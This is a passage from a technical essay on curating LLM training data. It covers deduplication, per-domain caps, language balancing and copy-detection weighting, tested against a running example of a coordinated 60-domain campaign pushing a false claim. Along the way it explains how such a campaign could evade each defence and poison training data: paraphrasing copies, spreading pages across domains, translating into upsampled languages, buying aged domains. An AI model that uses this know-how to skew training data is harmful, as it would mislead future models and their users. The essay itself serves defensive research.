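A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. If a pair scores above a chosen threshold, the software treats one of the documents as redundant. A later method called D4 runs MinHash and then SemDeDup, clusters the remaining documents and removes the most typical ones in each cluster. Albalak and colleagues point out that researchers had tested these methods only on noisy Common Crawl data, and that the model SemDeDup uses to produce embeddings is not especially good at that task.

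Choosing a threshold is difficult because an embedding reflects a text's subject as well as its claim. "The dam failed in 1931" and "The dam did not fail in 1931" share a subject, a date and nearly all their words. A strict threshold misses many paraphrases, while a loose one may put pages for and against a claim in the same cluster. If all 120 original texts for claim A and all 12 for claim B were in one cluster, keeping one page at random would preserve claim A and remove claim B, the true one, 91% of the time.

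Even so, developers of large models have a growing reason to deal with paraphrases. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. The organisation's 100 individually written pages might then affect a large model much as 100 copies of one page would. Most published tests of deduplication use small models and could therefore miss this effect.

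### How much to remove

Early evidence favoured removing as much duplication as possible. In the 2021 paper that introduced the 50-token method, models trained on deduplicated versions of C4 reproduced about a tenth as much memorised text as a model trained on the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that a model trained on the original C4 had memorised 3.6% of the passages that appeared in it fewer than 35 times, while a model trained after exact deduplication had memorised 1.2% of them. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) argued for removing duplicates across all the datasets in a mixture, because deduplicating each dataset separately leaves any overlap between them.

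Removing near-duplicates across all of FineWeb's crawls hardly improved the benchmark scores of models trained on the data, which surprised its developers. They worked back from the newest of 96 crawls to the oldest, cutting 36 trillion tokens of filtered text to 4 trillion and removing up to 90% of the oldest crawls. To compare the data with and without deduplication, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each version.

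To find out why, Penedo and colleagues trained one model on the 31 billion tokens of a 2013 crawl that had survived deduplication. They trained another on text that had been removed from the same crawl, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text performed better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the text that had survived.

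The order of removal explains much of this. A good page that stays online for ten years appears in many crawls, and deduplication keeps only the newest copy. Old crawls are left largely with material that never appeared again, much of it junk. In the deduplicated collection as a whole, a useful page that the crawler captured 50 times counts no more than a page of keywords it captured once.

Removing duplicates separately within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better scores, level with RefinedWeb. The team also tried lighter deduplication across crawls, such as keeping one document per URL or one copy of each line, but every method lowered the scores. The team hypothesizes that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

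The team acknowledges that a 350-billion-token sample from a 20-trillion-token collection contains far fewer repeats than the whole collection, so a full training run would expose the model to more duplication than the tests did. The benchmarks are also limited to common sense and exam questions. They don't measure how a model handles a disputed claim, or whether it has learned something that only a few pages state.

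Deduplicating each crawl separately lets a text survive once per crawl, which changes the ratio of documents supporting claims A and B. If the crawler captured the organisation's pages in 60 crawls and the opposing pages in 20, the 120 original texts for claim A would leave 7,200 documents and the 12 for claim B would leave 240, a ratio of 30 to 1. But if the organisation set up its sites only three crawls ago and the opposing pages had appeared in 60, claim B would lead by 720 documents to 360. Pages that stay online longer leave more copies in the data, which favours an old archive over a new campaign.

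### Duplicate counts as a sign of quality

Some developers now remove all the duplicates they can find, but record the number of copies and use it to decide how often to repeat the surviving text in training. The K2-V2 developers adopted this approach from TxT360, an earlier dataset that supplied most of their web text. They argue that full deduplication makes any repetition in training a deliberate choice. They set the repetition weights by judgement, with some help from small experiments. The last column below gives a contributor's exposures per published page for the smallest cluster size in each range.

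| Documents in the cluster | Times the surviving text appears | Exposures per published page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6–100 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.08 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

The weights rise much more slowly than the number of copies, so mass copying still adds little exposure per copy. However, copying a text once triples its exposure. If the organisation replaced its 500 near-duplicates with 250 texts published twice each, those 500 pages would get 750 exposures. A library that mirrored the local archive would also triple the exposure of the archive's pages.

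The highest weight is hard to justify, because *K2-V2* reports that clusters of 1,000 or more documents mostly contain templated text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. But clusters this large supply less than 0.01% of the training mixture, so the choice probably made little difference to the model.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) criticise the TxT360 weights in *FineWeb2*, which presents a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages. They argue that fixed cluster sizes don't suit languages with much less text, and that the weights favour the most heavily copied documents, which tend to be of lower quality. They instead base the weights on the quality filters they already apply, measuring the share of documents the filters remove at each cluster size. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, every size with a rate above the overall average gets 1, and the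 rest get weights in between.

The filters removed an above-average share of French documents that occurred only once and of those with the most copies. Most other languages the team checked showed a similar pattern. The new weights generally improved benchmark scores. They remove the extra weight for very large clusters, but they can give medium-sized clusters more weight than TxT360 does. If clusters of 25 had the lowest removal rate, each of the organisation's master texts would appear ten times instead of five. The archive's pages, which occur only once, would get a weight of 1.

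Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, used a simpler rule for a dataset of European Portuguese. They removed near-duplicates within each of 71 collections from Portugal's national web archive, which cut 731 million documents to 148 million. Each remaining document has an optional weight that rises with the size of its cluster, up to a cap for very large clusters, which the team regards as a sign of spam or boilerplate. A cap limits claim A only if it takes effect below 25 copies. If the cap were higher and weights were strictly proportional to cluster size, the organisation would regain its original 50 to 1 advantage.

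All these schemes rely on the number of documents in a cluster, which mixes two things. A count of 25 may mean that a crawler saw one page 25 times over several years, or that 25 sites carried the same text on one day. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at the software company Salesforce that records separately how many crawls a document appears in and how many web domains carry it, and treats the counts as two signals among many. The distinction is valuable against coordinated groups, because an organisation that puts a text on 25 domains in an afternoon can't make Common Crawl have captured it in 2015.

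Nijkamp and colleagues also object to partial deduplication because the remaining copies affect the mixture without anyone having chosen their weight. Their experiments suggest that documents with many copies are often better, though they acknowledge that published evidence for this is limited. For Beam's English web text, Reflection bases repetition on quality scores instead of duplicate counts and caps each document at about two appearances.

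### Keeping every version

A developer can also keep all the duplicates and control how often each cluster appears in training, as developers of protein models already do. These models train on protein sequences, written as strings of letters, and some protein families have far more recorded variants than others. The public database UniRef clusters these sequences by similarity. To train the protein model ESM-2, researchers at Meta sampled evenly from clusters of sequences that are at least about 50% identical, then picked a sequence from within the chosen cluster. A cluster of 1,000 sequences was therefore no more likely to be chosen than a cluster of one.

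Applied to web pages, this method would give each cluster one share of exposures, so each page in a cluster of 25 would get a twenty-fifth of that share. Vinagre and colleagues make this possible with an option that keeps every duplicate and labels it with its cluster. Nijkamp and colleagues keep only some of the duplicates, choosing several of the best versions from each cluster so that repeated exposures can use different wording.

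Even sampling does less damage than deletion when the software makes a mistake. If it wrongly groups the archive's yearly flood records, each year still appears some of the time. The archive page with 24 falsified copies would get one in 25 of the group's exposures, whereas keeping one page at random would probably delete it. On average, though, the forgeries get 96% of the exposures under both methods. Even sampling suits proteins better than web pages because nobody creates fake protein families to gain a larger share of a model's training.

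### What remains of claim A's advantage

The table applies these methods to the running example, assuming that one crawl captured every page, each copy differs slightly from the others, and all pages pass the quality filters.

| Treatment | Claim A | Claim B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashing of whole pages | 600 | 12 | 50 to 1 |
| MinHash, one text kept per cluster | 120 | 12 | 10 to 1 |
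| Even sampling of MinHash clusters | 120 | 12 | 10 to 1 |
| MinHash, then TxT360's weights | 200 | 12 | About 17 to 1 |
| MinHash, then FineWeb2's method with the top weight for clusters of 25 | 300 | 12 | 25 to 1 |
| MinHash, after the organisation changes one word in ten in every copy | About 600 | 12 | 50 to 1 |

MinHash cuts claim A's advantage to a fifth. With TxT360's weights, each of the 20 master texts appears five times, and the 100 individually written pages bring the total to 200. The organisation recovers 80 of the 480 exposures that deduplication removed, only because it had copied its texts. Claim B gains nothing, since each of its pages is unique.

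None of these treatments reduces the influence of the 100 pages that the organisation wrote individually, and those pages alone outnumber claim B's by more than eight to one. Deduplication also keeps comments that campaigners post under unrelated articles, because the text around each comment is different. A writing tool can easily change one word in ten, so deduplication limits groups that copy carelessly far more than groups that paraphrase.

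## Caps and flattened sampling by web domain

A source cap limits how many pages each web domain may supply. Because it doesn't compare texts, rewording copies to hide them from MinHash won't get more pages past it. A contributor can get more pages in by spreading them over more domains, and the organisation behind claim A already has 60.

### Three rules and the bound they give

The simplest rule is a hard cap. From a domain with *n* pages, a developer who sets the cap at *c* keeps

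min(*n*, *c*)

pages. Domains at or below the cap lose nothing.

A percentage cap limits each domain to a share of the dataset, and its effect depends on whether the developer measures that share against the original total or the total left after capping. Suppose three domains have 80, 10 and 10 pages, and none may supply more than half. Half of the original total is 50 pages, but keeping 50 pages from the largest domain gives it 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%. To make it half of the remaining total, the developer can keep only 20 of its 80 pages. A percentage cap also allows more pages per domain as the dataset grows.

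A softer rule gives a domain with *n* pages a weight of *n*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. An α of 1 keeps each domain's original share of the data, and an α of 0 gives every domain the same weight.

| Pages on the domain | Hard cap of 100 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

Flattened sampling never cuts a large domain off completely, but it strongly favours pages on small domains. With α = 0.5, the only page on a one-page site gets 1,000 times the weight of a page on a site with a million pages.

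A hard cap also limits a coordinated group's share of the data. If the group holds *m* web domains, it can keep at most *mc* pages. The whole dataset keeps the sum of min(*n*, *c*) over all domains, so the group's share is at most

*mc* / Σ min(*n*, *c*)

The developer sets the cap per domain, *c*, but the group decides how many domains to use, *m*, so the cap doesn't limit the group's total. The sample that Wettig and colleagues studied had about 14.7 million domains. With a cap of one page per domain, a group with 60 domains could supply at most 0.0004% of the pages, and it would need about 147,000 domains to reach 1%. But even a tiny share may be enough to plant a behaviour if that takes only a fixed number of documents, regardless of the dataset's size.

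The softer rule rewards splitting at every size. A group that spreads *N* pages evenly over *m* domains gets a total weight of

*m* (*N*/*m*)^α = *N*^α *m*^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, the organisation's original 600 pages would have a total weight of 24 on a single domain, 190 split across 60 domains and 600 split across 600 domains. Under a hard cap, splitting them further adds no weight once every domain is below the cap.

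### Claims A and B under a cap per domain

MinHash left claim A with 120 texts and claim B with 12. Suppose claim A has two texts on each of the organisation's 60 domains. Claim B still has seven pages at the local archive and one on each of five other domains.

| Rule | Claim A | Claim B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 120 | 12 | 10 to 1 |
| At most 5 pages per domain | 120 | 10 | 12 to 1 |
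| At most 2 pages per domain | 120 | 7 | 17 to 1 |
| At most 1 page per domain, or α = 0 | 60 | 6 | 10 to 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 85 | 7.6 | 11 to 1 |

A cap of two pages per domain makes the ratio worse, because it removes five of the archive's seven pages and none of the organisation's. No rule in the table improves on 10 to 1, the ratio of the two sides' domain counts.

The cap is more useful where deduplication has failed. If the organisation had changed one word in ten to get all 600 pages past MinHash, a cap of two pages per domain would still cut them to 120, and the ratio would fall from 50:1 to 17:1.

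The table understates how much the archive would lose, because it counts only pages that state one of the two claims, while a real cap applies to every page on a domain. If the archive had 700 pages, seven of them stating claim B, a cap of 100 pages chosen at random would keep one of the seven on average. A ten-page site built to spread claim A would lose nothing. Caps do the most harm to large specialist sites, whose knowledge may exist nowhere else.

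### Limits in search and crawling

Search engineers had a version of this rule in the 1990s. Bharat and Henzinger (1998), in *Improved Algorithms for Topic Distillation in a Hyperlinked Environment*, corrected Jon Kleinberg's ranking method, which gave each page two scores. A page's authority score was the sum of the hub scores of the pages linking to it, and its hub score was the sum of the authority scores of the pages it linked to. The method recalculated both scores until they stabilized. If a hundred pages on one host linked to the same outside page, they raised its authority score, which raised their own hub scores, which raised its authority score again.

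Under their correction, when *k* pages on one host link to the same page on another host, each link counts 1/*k* towards that page's authority, so together they count as one link. A matching rule divides the hub credit a page gets for linking to many pages on one other host. Bharat and Henzinger tested the change on 28 queries, with three volunteers judging the results. The share of good pages among the top ten rose from 46% to 58% for authorities and from 56% to 73% for hubs. On the five rarest queries, the figure for authorities rose only from 18% to 24%. Bharat and Henzinger suspected that rare topics had too few links for the method to work.

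Bharat and Henzinger acknowledged that they treated everything on a host as the work of one author or organisation. Under their rule, a thousand bloggers on one host would share a single vote, while someone who owned 60 hosts would get 60 votes. Bharat's later work on Hilltop addressed the second error by testing whether hosts were affiliated.

Common Crawl also limits each domain, but the limit depends on how well other sites link to that domain. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides for language researchers, gives the limits for 2022. Domains between the best-linked and the least-linked get limits on a logarithmic scale.

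| Limit | Top-ranked domains | New domains and those ranked below 64 million |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

One top-ranked domain could therefore supply as many pages as 35,000 new domains. The organisation's ten-page sites are far below the lowest limit. Subdomains (separate hosts under one web domain) would give a new domain at most 200 extra addresses, because the limit of 1,000 applies to all its hosts together. The limits affect large platforms more. Nagel lists 5.2 million known subdomains of the blogging platform blogspot.com in 2021, and a limit of 500,000 admits fewer than one in ten of them.

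The crawler also waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which limits a 14-day crawl to about 242,000 requests per host. Many large sites exclude it from some or all of their pages. Common Crawl warns in its statistics that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented for these reasons.

These limits apply to each crawl separately, but developers usually pool many crawls. Baack (2024) reports in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, that about half of the addresses in each crawl also appeared in earlier ones. If a new domain filled its allotment of 1,000 pages in every crawl, and half of those pages were new in each crawl after the first, ten crawls would collect 5,500 different pages from it. A developer who wants a firm limit has to apply it again after pooling.

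### Balancing languages, concepts and topics

Much of the evidence on caps and flattened sampling comes from experiments that limit how much of the training data is in each language or on each subject. These experiments show how flattening affects a model, but they don't limit how much data comes from any one contributor.

Developers of multilingual models often sample each language in proportion to *n*^α, where *n* is the amount of text in that language. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several models as "temperatures", equal to 1/α. These correspond to α = 0.7 for Google's mBERT and α = 0.3 for its later mT5. In mC4, mT5's training data, English has about 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. With α = 0.3, English gets only about 31 times the weight, so training uses each Yoruba text about 3,000 times as often as each English one.

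In a trillion-token training run, this setting repeats the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues compared three model sizes and found that such repetition made the largest model clearly overfit on Yoruba. Its predictions for Yoruba text outside the training data got worse as training went on. The smallest model showed no obvious sign of this in a run of the same length, so tests on small models can miss the problem.

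Their alternative, UniMax, starts with the smallest language and offers it an even share of the training budget. If that would repeat the language's text more than *N* times, the language gets exactly *N* repetitions and the rest of the budget passes to the larger languages. A language with *n* characters therefore receives

min(*Nn*, *u*)

where *u* is the even share left for the largest languages. This is a hard cap combined with a limit on upsampling. English and Chinese get equal amounts if Chinese can fill its share within *N* repetitions, although mC4 has 70 times as much English.

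Chung and colleagues found that UniMax outperformed temperature sampling on a question-answering test in nine languages. Parmar and colleagues applied the same rule to English datasets such as books, news and web pages. With no dataset repeated, their model averaged 67.1% on their benchmarks, against 65.9% with weights chosen by hand. Allowing up to four repetitions reduced UniMax's score to 66.6%. They attributed the drop to having far more text than the run could use, so that repeats displaced new material. For programming languages, a version of the *n*^α rule did slightly better than UniMax. Developers still use modified versions of UniMax. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes models trained once on the available Swedish and Persian text, about 4.5 times on the Estonian text and six times on the text in most other languages.

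Flattening by language can increase a contributor's influence. If the organisation translated its 600 pages into a language whose data is repeated 100 times in training, the translated pages would get 60,000 exposures in total. A UniMax limit of six passes would reduce that to 3,600. Translations of claim B would be repeated just as often, but the six unconnected sites are less likely to produce any.

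Xu, Xie and colleagues studied caps on concepts in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023). They tried to reconstruct the training data of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Their method, MetaCLIP, has three steps.

1. It compiles a list of 500,000 words and phrases, called entries, from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet.
2. It searches the English captions of images in Common Crawl and keeps each pair of image and caption whose caption contains an entry. About half of the pairs pass, which leaves 1.6 billion.
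3. An entry found in *n* captions selects each of them with probability 20,000/*n*, or with certainty if *n* is 20,000 or less. A pair stays in the dataset if at least one entry selects it.

On average, each entry thus selects min(*n*, 20,000) pairs. Only 16,000 entries exceeded the limit, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches. "Photo" appeared in 54 million captions, so that entry selected about one in 2,700 of them. By these figures, the cap raises the rarer entries' share of selections from about 5% to more than 40%. Another 114,000 entries matched nothing, and the cap can't add pairs for them.

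Xu and colleagues then trained one model on the 400 million selected pairs and another on all 1.6 billion, for the same number of steps.

| Test | All 1.6 billion pairs | 400 million balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 tasks | 56.6% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 61.9% | 65.5% |
| Bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% |
| Car models | 77.0% | 70.7% |

The balanced model did better on average with a quarter of the data, and much better on birds. It did worse on cars, which shows that a cap can also discard useful examples. The same trade-off appeared in a larger experiment, where the smallest model did worse on birds and better on cars with a limit of 170,000 pairs per entry than with 20,000. Its average hardly changed.

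Xu and colleagues also tried applying the cap during training, so that the model could train on different examples of common concepts over time. This raised the average slightly, to 58.5%. A developer who made several passes over web text could likewise use a different two of the archive's seven pages in each pass instead of deleting five of them.

MetaCLIP's limit applies to what a caption mentions, regardless of who wrote it, so one company could supply all 20,000 pairs allowed for an entry. The company could also add a rare bird's name to all its captions, and if fewer than 20,000 captions in total then contained that name, the software would keep them all.

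Balancing by topic also leaves contributors' relative weights unchanged. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They trained 512 small models on different mixtures to predict which proportions would do best on two benchmarks, and capped each topic and format at 6.5 times its natural rate. A larger model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 54.6% over nine tasks, compared with 51.6% without rebalancing. But the pages stating claims A and B share a topic, so changing its weight multiplies both by the same factor and the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Reweighting formats could raise or lower the ratio, depending on whether developers favoured pages that look like the organisation's or the archive's.

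### How common caps on websites are

Published accounts of web datasets discuss blocklists and quality filters much more than caps on websites. Baack describes four typical ways developers filter Common Crawl: selecting languages, applying keyword lists and simple rules, scoring pages with a classifier, and deduplicating. Some of the keyword rules exclude unwanted sites by address, but none of the four approaches sets a limit on how much an accepted site can contribute. Wettig and colleagues similarly describe recent work as focused on simple rules and quality filters. Some developers may well cap websites without reporting it, but Common Crawl's allotments could be the only such limit behind many datasets.

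The large number of small websites is a practical obstacle to caps. In Wettig and colleagues' sample, a cap of 1,000 documents would affect only about one domain in 800. A cap low enough to restrict the organisation's ten-page sites would also restrict millions of ordinary ones.

### The price of another domain

A cap per host offers little protection, because the owner of a web domain can create subdomains for free. A cap per domain forces the owner to buy more domains, but they are cheap. An ordinary .com address costs roughly ten dollars a year, so the organisation's 60 domains cost about $600 a year. Under a cap of two pages per domain, they allow it 120 pages, and another $600 a year would double that.

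Registering a domain doesn't ensure that the crawler visits it. Nagel told Player One (2018), in *New to Common Crawl*, that each monthly crawl reached about 30 million of some 300 million registered domains, and that low-ranking ones had little chance of inclusion. The organisation would therefore need links from outside sites as well as domain names. Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality partly because link farms, groups of sites built to link to one another, inflate it less easily than they inflate PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine. Waiting can also help, since a year of crawls reached about 55 million different domains.

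Spammers have nevertheless entered the archive on a large scale. Nagel describes a spam cluster that supplied 56 million pages from 70,000 domains to the October 2017 crawl, or 1.5% of that crawl. Counting those found through links, the cluster had 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains. A cap of ten pages per domain would have reduced the 56 million pages to at most 700,000.

Common Crawl responded by limiting subdomains and blocking the worst clusters. One of its spam tests multiplies a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains. Blogspot.com has millions of blogs but scores only about 124 million, because it ranks 24th. The spam domain at the top of Nagel's list ranks lower than 33 millionth and has almost a million subdomains, so it scores about 34 trillion. Once engineers have found a few members of a cluster, they can follow the dense links among them to find the rest. Neither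 the score nor the links would reveal sixty plain sites that rarely link to one another.

A developer could also limit the influence of new domains by applying a lower cap to any domain absent from crawls of, say, five years ago. The lower cap would apply to most sites set up for a recent campaign, but also to honest new sites. The organisation behind a campaign could get around it by buying expired domains with a long history or by setting up its sites years in advance.

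A developer could also apply one cap to all domains that appear to have been registered in the same batch. If the organisation had registered its sites in 12 batches of five, a cap of two pages per batch would leave claim A with 24 pages against claim B's seven. The organisation could defeat this rule by registering each name on a different day. Grouping by date alone would also put unrelated sites under the same cap, because thousands of customers register names on any given day. The developer would therefore need further evidence, such as shared servers or repeated text.

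A cap by owner addresses the problem most directly. With two pages per owner, claim A keeps two pages and claim B keeps seven, so the true claim finally leads. For this to work, the developer must identify owners almost perfectly. If the developer links 58 of the 60 domains to the organisation and treats the other two as independent, claim A has six pages and still trails. If the developer misses a third domain, claim A has eight pages and leads again.

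## Weighting sources by their independence

A cap by owner puts the true claim ahead only if the developer traces nearly all of the organisation's sites. With independence weighting, the developer instead estimates how likely two sources are to be wrong together. The developer can estimate this from the sources' statements without knowing who owns the sources, and can then apply a gradual discount instead of a fixed limit.

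### What independence means

Two sources are independent on some question if, given the truth, one source's statement tells a reader nothing more about the other's. If *t* is the truth and *x* and *y* are the two statements, this means

P(*x*, *y* | *t*) = P(*x* | *t*) × P(*y* | *t*)

where the vertical bar stands for "given". The condition matters because accurate sources agree with each other simply by being right. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the example of two large booksellers, whose catalogues would match closely even if neither had copied from the other. Only the sources' errors can show whether they are connected.

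Two honest reporters write about a factory closure using the same press release. Suppose such releases give the wrong number of lost jobs one time in ten, and each reporter, working alone, catches half of these errors. Each then prints a wrong number 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same closure 0.25% of the time. Because they share a source, both are wrong 2.5% of the time, ten times as often, even though they have never spoken to each other. Clemen (1987) studied this kind of dependence between experts who share information in *Combining Overlapping Information*.

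The two reporters would also use different words and might work for different owners, but neither fact makes them independent. The organisation behind claim A wrote 100 of its pages individually, yet all 100 repeat what one owner decided. Sources can also be independent even if they share wording or an institution. Two witnesses who both write "the mill flooded in 1931" may never have met, and researchers at one university often contradict one another.

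Sources that disagree can also be dependent. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a film reviewer who always gives the opposite of another reviewer's rating, so anyone who knows one set of ratings can predict the other. An organisation could likewise run sites that contradict each other on details while all supporting claim A.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose *n* sources estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and any two sources' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of the estimates then has variance

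σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When ρ is above zero, this never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *n* becomes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

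The next table applies the formula to the running example. The correlations are assumptions. Each domain's weight is the effective number divided by the number of domains.

| | Web domains | ρ | Effective number | Weight of each domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim B | 6 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Claim A, if the developer recognises the coordination | 60 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.018 |
| Claim A, if the developer misses it | 60 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.14 |

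Claim B leads by 3.6 to 1 if the developer recognises the coordination, and trails by 2.2 to 1 if not. The developer's estimate of ρ for claim A's domains does not have to be exact, because claim B leads whenever that estimate is above about 0.24.

The organisation gains much less from buying more domains than it would under a cap per domain. When ρ is 0.9, 600 domains still count as 1.1. Even if the developer misses the coordination, a 61st domain adds only 0.02 to the effective number, and 600 domains count as 9.9.

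The ceiling also discards evidence from wide agreement if the developer overestimates the correlation between ordinary sites. If the developer assumes a correlation of 0.1 between all unconnected sites, a fact that 1,000 of them state counts as 9.9 independent sources, barely more than a claim repeated across the organisation's 60 undetected domains.

A developer may also recognise only part of the network. When correlations are unequal, the effective number of sources is the sum of all entries in the inverse of the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of sources. Suppose the developer finds 56 of the organisation's domains and gives the other four a correlation of 0.1 with every site. Claim A then counts as 3.6 and still trails. If the developer misses a fifth domain, it counts as 4.05 and draws level. The cap of two pages per owner failed after three missed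 domains, so weighting can withstand only slightly more missed domains than the cap.

The formula assumes that errors are accidental and centred on the true value, but the organisation's error is deliberate. An effective number of 1.1 therefore still gives the organisation roughly the weight of one honest source.

### Estimating dependence from shared errors

Nobody can look up ρ for a pair of websites, but researchers who build databases from conflicting sources have worked on a closely related problem, finding out which sources copy from which. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) starts with an invented example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one list is entirely correct, and two of the other four are copied from a third. A majority vote then gets three of the five employers wrong.

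Their method relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two independent sources may both give the right answer, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong one, so a shared error suggests copying.

In this calculation, sources 1 and 2 are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂. Each question has *w* possible wrong answers, and a source that errs is equally likely to give any of them. A source that copies does so with probability *c* for each answer, and otherwise answers independently.

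| Answers to one question | Probability if the sources are independent | Probability if source 2 copies from source 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | *a*₁*a*₂ | *ca*₁ + (1 − *c*)*a*₁*a*₂ |
| Same wrong answer | (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / *w* | *c*(1 − *a*₁) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / *w* |
| Different answers | *d* | (1 − *c*)*d* |

The middle row follows because an independent source gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *a*)/*w*, and the two sources could agree on any of the *w* wrong answers. The quantity *d* is the probability remaining after the first two rows. In the right-hand column, source 2 either copies source 1's answer, right or wrong, or answers independently.

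The software multiplies these probabilities over all the questions that both sources answer. The result is *L*₀ if the sources are independent, *L*₁ if source 2 copies from source 1, and *L*₂ if source 1 copies from source 2. If π is the probability of independence before looking at the answers, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

P(independent | answers) = π*L*₀ / (π*L*₀ + ½(1 − π)*L*₁ + ½(1 − π)*L*₂)

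*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) works through an example in which ten invented sources name the capitals of five American states, with π and *c* set to 0.8 and *w* to 50. Two of the sources are right only a fifth of the time. The last column below gives the likelihood of each observation if one of these two copied from the other, divided by its likelihood if neither did. Because the software cannot establish with certainty which answers are right, the calculation gives each wrong answer a small probability of being true.

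| State | The two sources' answers | Likelihood under copying, relative to independence |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Both "Atlantic" (wrong) | 48.8 |
| New York | Both "New York" (wrong) | 47.4 |
| Florida | Both "Miami" (wrong) | 46.2 |
| Arizona | Both "Phoenix" (right) | 4.96 |
| Texas | "Houston" and "Arlington" (both wrong) | 0.2 |

The product is about 106,000, which reduces the probability of independence from 0.8 to 0.00004. The shared right answer is also evidence against independence, because two sources this inaccurate would rarely both be right on their own.

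Two other sources in the example, each right 99% of the time, also share four answers, all of them correct. Each shared answer is only 1.008 times as likely if one source copied the other as it is if they were independent, so the probability of independence falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

### Turning copying into votes

A source that copies some answers may have found others itself, so Dong and colleagues reduce its vote instead of removing it. The software goes through the sources that give the same answer, one at a time. The vote of source *S* is

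I(*S*) = Π (1 − *c* × P(*S* and *R* are dependent))

where the product runs over every source *R* that the software has already counted. The software tries to count an original before its copiers. A clue to the direction is that a copier's borrowed answers often differ in accuracy from its own.

With *c* at 0.8 and copying practically certain, the first source counts as 1, the second as 0.2 and the third as 0.04. As copies are added, the total approaches 1/*c*, or 1.25, so this rule also has a ceiling. In the running example, the rule reduces claim A's 60 domains to 1.25 votes if the software detects the copying. If the software finds no evidence about any pair of sources for either claim and leaves the probability of copying at 0.2, claim A gets 6.25 votes and claim B gets 4.05.

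The full method also gives accurate sources more weight. Each source's vote is multiplied by ln(*wa*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is its accuracy. But the software can only measure accuracy once it knows the right answers, and it needs the accuracies to find those answers. It therefore works in rounds:

1. It starts with the same accuracy for every source and the same probability for every answer.
2. It calculates the probability of copying for each pair of sources.
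3. It adds up the discounted votes and updates the probability that each answer is right.
4. It sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies settle, or stops if its choice of answers starts switching back and forth.

Dong and colleagues stress that the software must consider copying from the first round. Otherwise a heavily copied source wins the early votes, its errors are accepted as true, and the copying becomes hard to detect. In the state capitals example, three connected sources name New York as the capital of New York State. The software gives this answer a probability of 0.84 after one round and 0.02 after five, while the probability of the correct answer, Albany, rises from 0.07 to 0.94.

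### Tests on bookstores, flights and weather

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the names on the covers.

| Method | Share of books with the correct authors | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 0.79 | 1.1 |
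| Copy detection only | 0.83 | 28.3 |
| Both | 0.87 | 185.8 |
| Both, with credit for similar author lists | 0.89 | 197.5 |

Copy detection helped more than any other change. Among the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, the software classified 508 as dependent. The ten stores that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a majority vote among them got only 58% of the books right. Being copied often is thus poor evidence of quality, which also matters for developers who use duplicate counts to decide how often to repeat a text.

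In *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) reimplemented 12 methods, ran them on several datasets and found less favourable results. They reformatted the book data and scored individual claims, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weighting by accuracy | Accuracy and copy detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books (877 sources) | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
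| Flights (38 sources) | 0.821 | 0.792 | 0.911 |
| Weather (16 sources) | 0.631 | 0.644 | 0.523 |

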